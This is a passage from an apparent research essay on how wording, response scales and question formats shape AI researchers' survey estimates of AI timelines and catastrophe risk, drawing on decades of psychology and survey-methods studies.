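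In 2016, the group asked about full automation of labour (FAOL) first named a job likely to be among the last automated. Their median estimates for that job were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automation, and their medians for FAOL were 50, 90 and 200 years. The near match suggests that they carried their answer about the hardest job over to the question about all jobs, which is sensible because full automation can't happen before the last job is automated. The group asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) wasn't prompted to think of the hardest task. If this explains the gap between the two groups' estimates, the HLMI answers are the less considered ones, and they would probably have been later if the survey had first asked for a task that machines will struggle with.

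The HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without disruption. The FAOL group was not, so it could allow for wars, bans or economic collapse. To explain the gap, though, it would have had to expect a great deal of disruption. Using the original method, Adamczewski puts the probability of HLMI by 2110 at 80% and of FAOL at 50%. If the groups otherwise agreed, disruption would have to prevent automation in three cases out of eight. For 2051, the probabilities are a little over 50% and 20%, which would require disruption in about six cases out of ten.

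The clause may account for part of the gap, but the answers about individual jobs make it implausible that it accounts for most of it. The 2023 retail question did not include the clause either, and the median chance of automating that job within 50 years was 90%. An answer that high implies a low probability of a collapse that stops AI progress in the next few decades.

Both definitions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, but "full automation of labor" sounds like a world where people have lost their jobs. A respondent who pictures that world will add years for regulation, investment and public resistance. The early dates for truck drivers and shop staff suggest that most respondents did not add many years for those jobs. They might have added more for judges or politicians, but no published result measures this.

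The job list looks like the strongest candidate for explaining the gap, because the answers show its likely influence. A future round could check by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the preceding jobs, and others the FAOL question with the disruption clause added. Any gap that remained after accounting for both changes would have to come from the definitions.

### What carries over to catastrophe

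The hundred-year question is in effect a fixed-years question with a single date. If answers about catastrophe followed the same pattern as answers about timing, asking how many years it will take for the risk to reach 5% would imply a higher risk within the century than the probabilities respondents have given. There is good reason to doubt that the pattern would hold. People who expect HLMI to arrive eventually can say when it will be 90% likely, but 42% of respondents to the long-run value question in 2023 put extremely bad outcomes below 5%, so many of them would have no year to give.

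The two formats gave probabilities of 50% and 30% for HLMI within 20 years, a smaller ratio than the factor of two between their estimates in years.

The job list raises a more relevant possibility, that considering specific cases first changes the estimate that follows. In 2023, some respondents rated the eleven worrying scenarios before answering the direct question about catastrophe. If the survey software chose these respondents at random, as it did for most blocks of questions, the public data can already be used to test whether thinking about particular dangers raises the estimate.

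The timing formats also allow a test of whether researchers work out the risk of catastrophe from their expectations about timing. People in the fixed-years group had already given later dates, because of the format they were assigned, when they reached the direct catastrophe question. If their risk estimates depend on those dates, they should give slightly lower answers to the hundred-year question, since later arrival leaves less of the century for things to go wrong. Equal answers would suggest that the risk estimates do not depend on the dates, and that the large framing effects on timing do not carry over to risk. Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski reports this comparison.

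## Experiments on response scales with the public and with other experts

AI Impacts has always asked for estimates of catastrophe as percentages, so nobody knows what its respondents would say on another scale. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried a second scale with members of the public, and their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

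### A percentage, then odds

The experiment accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament lasted from June to October. For comparison, the organisers asked 912 college graduates about the same risks. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%, which was also between those of the other two groups.

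The researchers then surveyed the same sample again and showed them a list of ten events with their probabilities. For example, a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. Respondents estimated the chance of each catastrophe by filling in X in "1-in-X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Ratio |
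|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The graduates answered a question about AI and another about extinction in general, and their estimates changed by nearly six orders of magnitude on both. Later accounts of the experiment each mention only one of these questions. Grace and colleagues describe the one about AI, while a 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, gives the 750,000-fold change for extinction in general.

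AI's share of the total risk hardly changed. The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for total risk when the graduates answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. Ratios of medians are rough, but the graduates seem to have kept their view of how AI compares with other dangers while their overall estimates fell sharply.

The same people also answered both times. Unless almost half of them had put the risk at practically zero the first time, a large share must have given two very different answers. The AI Impacts comparisons can't show this about any individual because they are between random groups.

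The second survey had a new scale and a list of examples, and the respondents had already thought about the question once, so the effects of these changes can't be told apart. Randomly assigning respondents to four groups, with percentages or odds and with or without examples, would separate the effect of the scale from that of the list.

### Did the examples correct people or anchor them?

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger argued that the examples correct people's answers. Most people don't deal with one-in-a-million chances in daily life and may not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. If the graduates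 also wrote 2% just to mean "very unlikely", the examples helped them choose a number that matched what they meant.

An example from the interview supports this, though one guess is weak evidence. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Hearing the figure for lightning led her to raise her guess to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the right answer, which Karger put at around 1 in 50,000.

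The graduates' answers were close to the probabilities of the rarest events they had just read about, which is evidence for anchoring. The institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger noted that they might be badly calibrated or might only mean that the risk is very low. Either way, the choice of examples strongly influences the estimates.

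Percentages also introduce a bias. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out that they require decimals below 1%. A graduate who believed the chance was 1 in 5,000 would have had to type 0.02%, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. With odds of 1 in X, a larger X means a smaller risk, but the same guide warns that readers may assume the opposite. Anyone who typed a huge X to express a huge danger would have accidentally lowered the median.

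Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, gives another reason why the percentages could be too high. People mostly ignore very unlikely events but tend to give them too much weight when asked about them directly. The institute planned to try comparative questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Researchers can check which method works best for lightning or falling fridges, where the true frequency is known, but they would have to assume that the same method works best for extinction.

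Neither of the graduates' medians deserves much trust as a probability. The first changed substantially when the question included a list of example probabilities, and the second seems to depend on how low the probabilities on that list were.

In the comments on the 2025 forum post, one of the institute's researchers argued that this is a problem of measuring low probabilities rather than framing in the usual sense of how a question is phrased. If the problem is confined to very small probabilities, it affects people who think extinction is extremely unlikely but have trouble expressing that as a percentage. Someone who really believes the chance is 20% would have no reason to change their answer after reading about lightning.

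### Whether AI researchers would move as far

As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the odds question on superforecasters or experts. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents might show a similar effect, but think subject knowledge and quantitative training may make it smaller. They also observe that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, although one might expect practice with small probabilities to lower them.

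The first argument is plausible but doesn't establish how much smaller the shift would be among researchers. If their answers shifted by a factor only a thousandth as large as the graduates', their median of 5% would still become 1 in 12,000. The second argument is weaker because thinking about AI risk is not the same as practising with rare events, and people who are already worried may be more likely to think about it.

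The spread of the researchers' answers gives a better reason to doubt that a different response scale would push their median below 1%. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question put the risk at 10% or more, and it is hard to read an answer that high as a clumsy way of writing "one in a million". If those people stood by their answers, the median could fall below 1% only if about 94% of everyone else answered below 1%. A change of scale seems unlikely to have that large an effect, though a fall from 5% to 2% or 3% would require a much smaller shift in the answers.

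### Naming the causes

The odds experiment does not explain why wording affects a probability, but psychologists have proposed several mechanisms. In support theory, which Tversky and Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

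P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a general description A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out the possibilities can therefore add support. Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has 19. The judged probability is 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose a questionnaire instead lists engineered weapons, loss of control and a gradual handover of power, with supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Their total support is 2, so the judged probability rises to 2/21, or 9.5%.

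In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. Others estimated the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

Doctors also judge a set of possibilities more likely when more of them are named. In *Probability Judgement in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave hospital doctors the case of a woman with abdominal pain. One group divided 100% among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. A second group's list also named three diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered for the first group. The second group gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

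The theory is consistent with the higher answers to the AI Impacts loss-of-control question, but doesn't predict them. It predicts that estimates for the parts will add up to at least the estimate for the whole, not that the estimate for one part will exceed it. Tversky and Koehler also found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so the effect might shrink if a survey asked in how many of 100 possible futures AI causes a catastrophe.

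### The pull towards equal shares

When a questionnaire divides the future into a list of outcomes, the length of the list matters as well. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every outcome the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a model of this kind as a weighted sum, which in simple form is

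P(A) = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × b

Here n is the number of outcomes on the list, b is the probability the person's own evidence supports, and λ is the strength of the pull. For someone with b = 4% and λ = 0.25, the answer is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8% with five outcomes and 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 4% = 15.5% with two.

The list of possibilities can also be implicit. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeats an earlier experiment, uses the example of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, hottest or not, starts from a probability of 1/2, while someone who thinks of seven days starts from 1/7.

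This may explain why the 2023 respondents gave a lower mean on the long-run value question, which has five outcomes, than on the general question, where the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. A λ of 0.24 and a b of 5.5% reproduce both means, 9% and 16.2%. But two adjustable numbers can nearly always match two means, and the same calculation for 2022 gives a λ of only about 0.06. The pull also can't have been equally strong for every respondent, because then nobody would have answered below 12% on the general question, and more than half did.

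A more believable version is that about a quarter of respondents split the probability evenly and the others used their own estimates. That would produce the same means, and it would show in the public data, where about a quarter of answers would be exactly 50% on the general question and exactly 20% on the long-run value question.

Fox and Clemen found that this effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found a similar pattern when people divided money or chose from menus, and the effect was again weaker among those with more relevant experience.

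The equal-shares effect cannot explain why the fixed-years format gives later dates for high-level machine intelligence. Horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years divide the future into four periods, so equal shares would mean probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The median answers in 2023 were below these figures at every horizon, so a pull towards equal shares would have raised them and made the dates earlier.

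### Fifty per cent as "no idea"

Some people who answer 50% do not mean a probability at all. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that they often mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. If a share q of respondents does this and the rest have a mean of m, the survey's mean will be

M = (1 − q) × m + q × 50%

With q = 10% and m = 5%, the mean is 9.5%, nearly twice what the people with an actual estimate believe.

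Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number Is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, link the excess of "50%" answers to open questions, where respondents supply their own number. Showing respondents a scale from 0 to 100% reduces this excess. The researchers also developed two ways to correct answers already collected, and applied them to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution.

AI Impacts' direct catastrophe questions are open in this way, so they may well have attracted some 50s of this kind. Suppose a tenth of the people who answered the general question in 2023 wrote 50% because they had no idea. Without them, the mean would fall from 16.2% to 12.4%. The median would barely change, because removing a tenth of the answers from the upper half moves the middle to the old 45th percentile. For the three direct questions together, that percentile was 5%, the same as the median.

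Giving people ranges to choose from doesn't solve the problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put a version of AI Impacts' general question to people at a Harvard book talk, with seven ranges as possible answers. The middle range was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and the median answer before the talk fell there. Only 17% were very or completely confident in their estimates. Some may have picked the middle range for lack of a better answer, but the estimates may also have been high because these people had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction and were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Nobody answered with a free number, so the effect of the ranges is unknown. The lowest range, "under 5%", also groups someone who thinks the chance is 4% with someone who thinks it is one in a million.

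Replacing numbers with words like "likely" would bring back an older problem. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) criticises the verbal questions traditionally used in attitude surveys and describes how economists came to ask for probabilities instead.

### Clinicians judging violence and physicians choosing treatments

Forensic clinicians estimate the risk of rare and serious events as part of their job, which makes them a better comparison for AI researchers than college graduates. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave psychologists and psychiatrists case summaries of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone after discharge. The clinicians gave lower estimates when the response scale offered more small probabilities to choose from. Teaching them how to make such judgements didn't remove the effect,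 and neither did asking for frequencies instead of probabilities.

The format also changed how clinicians acted on a risk estimate given to them. When they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like "Mr Jones" would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the frightening images that frequencies bring to mind, since "20 out of 100" makes people picture the twenty who attack someone.

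*On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) reports a comparable effect among physicians, who chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Of the physicians who read these figures as survival rates, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who read them as death rates.

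The lung cancer experiment, though more famous, is less relevant to a survey of AI researchers. The physicians received the probabilities and had to choose a treatment, whereas AI Impacts' respondents have to produce the probabilities themselves. The experiment with the clinicians' response scale is much more relevant, and it gives some reason to doubt that expertise would protect AI researchers from similar effects. Clinicians at least learn what happened to some of their patients, but AI researchers have had no feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

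### Fixed values against fixed probabilities

Decision analysts have long compared the two formats that AI Impacts uses for timing. They apply these formats to quantities of all kinds, so fixed years become fixed values. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found a slight but consistent advantage for fixed values. With fixed values, participants' answers were somewhat more accurate, less likely to contradict each other, and a little faster to give. Most participants also preferred this method.

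Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, instead favoured fixed probabilities. They had 1,147 people recruited online forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 when people were given probabilities and asked for values, but 0.26 when they were given values and asked for probabilities.

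The two results are compatible, because Abbas and colleagues assessed how good the answers were, while Zhu and colleagues assessed how consistently a format identifies good forecasters. The procedures also differed. Participants in the 2008 experiment compared chances, using a probability wheel in one method, while participants given fixed values in the 2024 study divided 100% among ranges. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats by different rules, and their simulations suggest that the rule for fixed values gives good and bad forecasters similar scores when an outcome is unsurprising. This difference in scoring may explain some of the gap in reliability.

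Neither study settles which of AI Impacts' timing forecasts to believe, and some people give nonsensical answers in each format. Zhu and colleagues found fixed-probability answers that were in the wrong order, and AI Impacts found impossible answers in its fixed-years format.

Analysts sometimes choose fixed values to reduce overconfidence, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. But overconfidence alone would not produce the AI Impacts pattern. A range that is too narrow around the same middle date gives probabilities that are too low at early dates and too high at late ones, so the curves from the two formats should cross. In 2023 they did not cross within the 40 years the survey covered. The curve fitted to the median fixed-probabilities answers was higher than the fixed-years medians at all three dates.

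## When a shifting answer shows an unformed view

Forensic clinicians and decision analysts are experts, yet their estimates changed with how a question was asked. Whether such a change means that a person had no view to begin with depends on what people do when they answer a survey question, and researchers disagree about that.

### Random answers, sampled considerations and constructed values

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) cite a US election survey that asked the same people about relations with Russia and the level of government services in January 1980 and again in June. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

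In 1964, Philip Converse proposed that survey answers fluctuate because many people have no meaningful opinion, even on prominent issues, but politely pick an answer anyway, almost at random. Political scientists call such answers "non-attitudes". Critics such as Christopher Achen replied that people do have stable opinions, and that their answers fluctuate because survey questions are vague.

Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. In their account, most people have reasons, which they call "considerations", for favouring each side of an issue. People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and a consideration is more likely to come to mind if they have thought about it recently. One teacher in their data wanted more government spending in May 1987 because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't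 mention education.

Their theory is about opinions on policy, but it applies easily to probabilities. Suppose a researcher has ten considerations about AI catastrophe, of which eight suggest a 5% risk and two suggest 40%. If only one comes to mind at a time, the researcher will answer 5% in four interviews out of five and 40% in the other, for an average of 12%. Suppose a new wording then makes each of the two worrying considerations twice as likely to come to mind as each of the others. The chance of answering 40% rises to one in three and the average rises to 16.7%, although the researcher's considerations haven't changed. In a large group of such researchers, the median would be 5% under both wordings.

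Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often have no stored value to report and build one while answering. His main evidence comes from gambles, including two bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked to name a selling price for each, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet put a higher price on the second.

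Slovic argues that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose between bets focus more on the chances of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to make the effect disappear, but it persisted. Others eventually eliminated it in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency.

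These accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Same question asked again | Different wording for a random group |
|---|---|---|
| Converse | Answers change almost at random | No consistent shift, unless the answer options change |
| Zaller and Feldman | Answers vary around a stable tendency | A shift towards whatever the wording brings to mind, mainly among people with mixed considerations |
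| Slovic | Answers may stay the same, because people repeat the same method | A shift towards the number or feature that the format makes prominent |

Converse's account gives the least support for treating a wording gap as a sign that people lack opinions. Two large groups answering at random would have about the same average, so a consistent gap between them means that people are responding to something in the question. The lack of a gap doesn't show that opinions are firm, either. Adding an example to the AI Impacts question about prioritising safety research made almost no difference, but random answers would have produced the same result.

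Zaller and Feldman's account has some direct support. In 1987, interviewers asked 457 Americans what came to mind about three political issues, and interviewed 360 of them again a month later. When people had to talk through an issue before answering, roughly 75% showed some ambivalence about it. Among people who described their thoughts just after answering a question on job guarantees, those whose comments all favoured one side gave the same answer in both interviews 91% of the time. Those whose comments were evenly divided did so half the time, though there were only seven of them. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) later found that changing how questions framed an issue changed support in two of four areas. Zaller has since accepted that the model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

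In the 1987 results, signs of conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether a person would change their answer a month later. The teacher, for instance, showed no conflict in either interview. Asking researchers in a survey whether they feel torn about AI risk could therefore miss many whose answers would change.

### Whether weak opinions move more

If sensitivity to wording is a sign of an unformed view, people with weak opinions should be more sensitive than people with strong ones. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested this with 27 experiments in national telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. In each experiment, a random half of the respondents heard one version of a question and the other half heard another. Everyone then said how strongly they felt about the issue,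 how important it was to them, or how certain they were.

The table shows how many percentage points further the wording moved people with weaker opinions than people with stronger ones. A negative number means people with stronger opinions moved further.

| What changed | Experiments | Extra movement among weaker opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 4 | 2.8 |
| Order of the questions | 5 | 2.8 |
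| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | 2 | −10.0 |
| Adding a counterargument | 9 | −2.8 |
| Agreeing with a statement instead of choosing between two | 4 | −5.4 |
| Offering a middle option | 3 | 17.2 |
| All experiments | 27 | −0.4 |

Only the middle option had the expected effect. When a question about penalties for marijuana offered "about the same as they are now", the share choosing it rose by 23 percentage points among people without strong feelings and by 9.5 among people with strong feelings. None of the other differences in the table was statistically significant.

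A single experiment could easily have misled the researchers. In 1979, changing the order of two questions about abortion shifted answers by 28 points among people who found the issue difficult and by 10 among people who were very certain. Three repetitions found no clear difference between the two groups. In another experiment, fewer people said they would "forbid" speeches against democracy than said they would "not allow" them. The gap was 17 points among people who were very certain and 19 among the rest. In a repetition that measured how strongly people felt, the gap was 22 points among those with intense feelings and zero among the others.

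Krosnick and Schuman argue that their follow-up questions were precise enough to identify weak opinions. They point out that such questions did identify the people whom a middle option attracts, and that in other studies they predict how stable an opinion is and how well it resists persuasion. Respondents rated the strength of their opinion only after hearing one of the two wordings, which might have affected their ratings. But when the researchers put both versions to the same people some months apart, they again found no reliable link between the wording effect and strength of feeling. They conclude that different wording effects have different causes, so no single trait is likely to predict who is prone to all of them.

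Other experiments did find a link between how people felt about an issue and how much their answers shifted. Zaller and Feldman describe one by Tourangeau and colleagues from 1989 in which earlier questions changed answers to later ones only among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Their answers shifted by 19 points on average, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Since these people cared a great deal, their sensitivity came from conflict rather than indifference. But in an experiment by Hippler and Schwarz about salting snowy streets, the choice between "forbid" and "allow" mattered mainly to people who were indifferent about the issue.

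Researchers have also looked for better measures of attitude strength. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, took several measures three weeks before an experiment on context, so the context could not influence them. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, used the speed and extremity of people's answers. Haddock and Rothman, in *Forming Judgement of Attitude Certainty, Intensity, and Importance*, had people list arguments about doctor-assisted suicide. Those with moderate opinions felt more certain after listing three arguments for their own side, which is easy, or seven against it, which is hard. People also seem to work out how firm their opinion is partly while answering, which is a good reason not to rely on a single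 rating.

A changed answer can be only weak evidence that someone is uncertain. Suppose half of a sample is very certain and half is not, and a wording change moves people in only one direction. With the "forbid" and "allow" effects of 17 points in the very certain half and 19 points in the other, someone whose answer depends on the wording has a 53% chance of being in the less certain half, barely more than the 50% for anyone in the sample. For the marijuana question's middle option, the same calculation would give a 71% chance of being in the half with weaker feelings.

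So how well a shifting answer indicates an unformed view depends on the kind of wording change, and nobody has measured this for the changes that AI Impacts makes, such as naming loss of control as the cause. The American experiments also tested opinions, which may behave differently from probabilities. Until someone runs such a test with researchers, the gap between the general and loss-of-control questions should barely change anyone's estimate of how many respondents had unformed views. Offering a middle option is the wording change most reliably linked to weak opinions, but the direct catastrophe questions have never included one.

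### Other signs in the survey data

Asking the same question again after a few weeks would be more informative, but AI Impacts has not published such a test. Each respondent in 2023 answered two catastrophe questions, which is a partial substitute, but both were in the same short survey. Someone who gave similar answers may have remembered the first number or still had the same considerations in mind, as the teacher did within each interview.

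A useful design would give half of the returning respondents the same wording and the other half a new one. If answers changed by 6 points on average with the same wording and by 8 with the new one, most of the change would not be due to wording. A large change under the same wording would point to an unformed view, unless the researcher had learned something in the meantime. Little change would be harder to interpret, because on Slovic's account a person can construct the same number twice without having a formed view.

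"Don't know" answers are a more direct sign of an unformed view, but the survey made them hard to give. Respondents could skip every question except the long-run value question, but few did. In 2023, 2,650 people finished the survey and 2,637 gave a usable answer to one of the direct catastrophe questions. Even the most-skipped question, about when AI researchers' own jobs could be automated, was answered by 90% of those who saw it. Some questions had an "I don't understand" option, but a person can understand a question and still have no idea of the answer. At most 22 of more than 1,300 people chose that option for any of the eleven worrying scenarios.

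These low numbers are weak evidence of real views, because Converse argued that people without opinions answer anyway. The 1980 election survey invited people to say they hadn't thought about an issue. In January, 9% were unsure about relations with Russia and 17% about government services. A similar invitation in the AI Impacts survey would probably produce far more "don't know" answers than there were skipped questions.

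Round numbers are common in the catastrophe answers, but a researcher who has carefully arrived at 4% may well write 5%. Clusters at the ends of a scale can be more revealing. When the 2023 survey asked how much less AI progress there would have been if funding or some other input had been halved, Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Nobody appears to have used the public data to check whether the same people give only very round numbers throughout the survey. Someone who only ever writes 0%, 50% or 100% may be choosing numbers with less care than someone who answers 3% to one question and 35% to another.

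Impossible answers are clear errors, but most of them probably reflect the format more than unformed views. Even a researcher with a definite forecast could misread the format. In 2023, Grace and colleagues dropped answers from 206 people because of falling probabilities, which appeared in about 3% of the 17,793 sets of timing answers, compared with just under 2% in 2022. On the direct catastrophe questions, they removed only two answers, both outside the range from 0% to 100%. This is not evidence of clearer thinking about catastrophe, because a respondent who gives a single number can hardly contradict themselves.

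The remaining sign is how much thought respondents said they had given the subject. Only 7.6% chose the top answer, "a great deal", for the timing of HLMI, and 10.3% chose it for social impacts. The answer just below was meant for people who had thought enough to have their own views, so respondents who didn't choose "a great deal" may still have had one.

The number of people in that category is unclear. One of Grace and colleagues' tables lists 1,113 people in the top two categories for social impacts, about 40% of all respondents. It reports that 71% of those people gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, but another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more. These results are hard to reconcile, so the 40% needs checking against the public data.

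### A settled view without a single number

Someone can have a firm view without having a specific number in mind. A researcher may have believed for years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is small but not negligible, and have no opinion on whether it is 4% or 9%. If they have to give a single percentage in a survey, their answer will be more precise than their belief, and the question's wording can influence which number they pick without changing what they believe.

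Slovic cites a related argument by the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that people may order their options only partially, so that for some pairs there is no fact about which option a person prefers. If beliefs work the same way, a researcher could be sure that catastrophe is more likely than one event and less likely than another, but have no view on how it compares with a third.

Suppose a researcher finds any probability from 2% to 15% reasonable and rejects anything outside that range. The researcher might answer as follows:

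| Wording | How the researcher might choose | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| General question | Takes the middle in terms of ratios, √(2 × 15) ≈ 5.5%, and rounds | 5% |
| Loss-of-control question | Thinks of a vivid story and goes to the top of the range | 15% |
| Long-run value question | Fills in the four other outcomes first and leaves as little as seems reasonable | 2% |
| Odds of 1 in X | Takes the middle of 1 in 50 and 1 in 6.7 | 1 in 28, or 3.5% |

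The highest answer is more than seven times the lowest, even though the belief is the same in every row. The general question alone could produce two answers, depending on how a researcher finds the middle between 2% and 15%. The ordinary midpoint is 8.5%, which rounds to 10%, so two researchers with identical beliefs could give the two medians found in 2023 by using different methods.

This researcher has a formed view in the sense that matters most to the survey's users, because under every wording they would say the risk is above 1% and below 20%. The wording would change their answers only to questions about numbers inside that range, such as whether the risk is at least 10%. The share of respondents giving at least 10% changes between the AI Impacts wordings, and vague beliefs make that kind of figure unstable.

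Vague beliefs could easily explain the 3.2-point difference between the mean answers to the general and loss-of-control questions. They could also explain much of the effect of format on timing, since a researcher may find both 17 and 34 years reasonable estimates of when HLMI becomes more likely than not. The gap between 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for the full automation of labour is harder to explain this way. If researchers saw the two as the same event, their ranges would have to be so wide that they hardly amounted to a view. For the college graduates whose median estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a range covering both numbers would rule out almost nothing that people disagree about.

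The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any result. After seeing two different answers, anyone can propose a range wide enough to include both. To test it, a survey would have to ask for the range first, such as the lowest and highest probabilities the respondent considers reasonable. A month later, it would use a different wording and ask for both the range and a single number.

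If the researcher's view is vague but settled, the new number should fall inside the original range and the range should stay roughly the same, whereas if the view is unformed, the range should move with the number. The limits of a vague belief are somewhat imprecise, so a change in the upper end from 15% to 12% would mean little. A change from 15% to 60% with no new information would show that the first range had not described a settled view either.

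## Whether seniority or safety experience reduces the effect

Experienced researchers could differ from their colleagues in level (how high their estimates are) or in sensitivity (how much their estimates change with the wording). Suppose junior researchers give an average of 16% on the general question and 20% on the loss-of-control question. If senior researchers give 8% on both, they have a lower level and no sensitivity to this wording. If they give 4% and 8%, their average level is lower still, but their estimates differ by 4 points between the two questions, the same as for the juniors.

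If wording mainly changes the answers of people who have no settled view, its effect should shrink with experience. Nearly all published comparisons between groups measure how high each group's estimates are, not how much wording changes them, so they can't test this.

### Seniority

Grace and colleagues report how many people in each group put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 5% or more in 2023:

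| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

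The paper concludes that seniority had little effect. This is fair for citations and PhD dates, since the share of researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more is within 5 points of the overall share in every group. Time in the field seems to matter more, because the share is almost 10 points lower among people with at least 20 years' experience. The share falls steadily across the three experience groups, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups overlap, and the most experienced people count in all three. Many researchers also answer exactly 5%, so a drop to 4% would remove them from the share.

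The paper doesn't give the size of these groups. Its comparison of HLMI forecasts by seniority covers 229 people for citations and 208 for time in the field, so the shares may also be based on a few hundred people. If 40 of them had 20 or more years in their field, the standard error of that group's share would be about 8 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecasts. But each comparison split the researchers into four groups of 36 to 65 people, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

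Where researchers studied seems to matter more than how senior they are. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median answer to the direct catastrophe questions was 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. The median was 5% in both academia and industry.

These are all differences in the level of the estimates. A researcher with 10,000 citations and a recent graduate could both answer 5% to the general question but give very different answers to the loss-of-control wording.

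### Two tables that disagree

Researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates on the direct catastrophe questions. The median was 9% among those who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 5% among those who had given it "little" or "very little".

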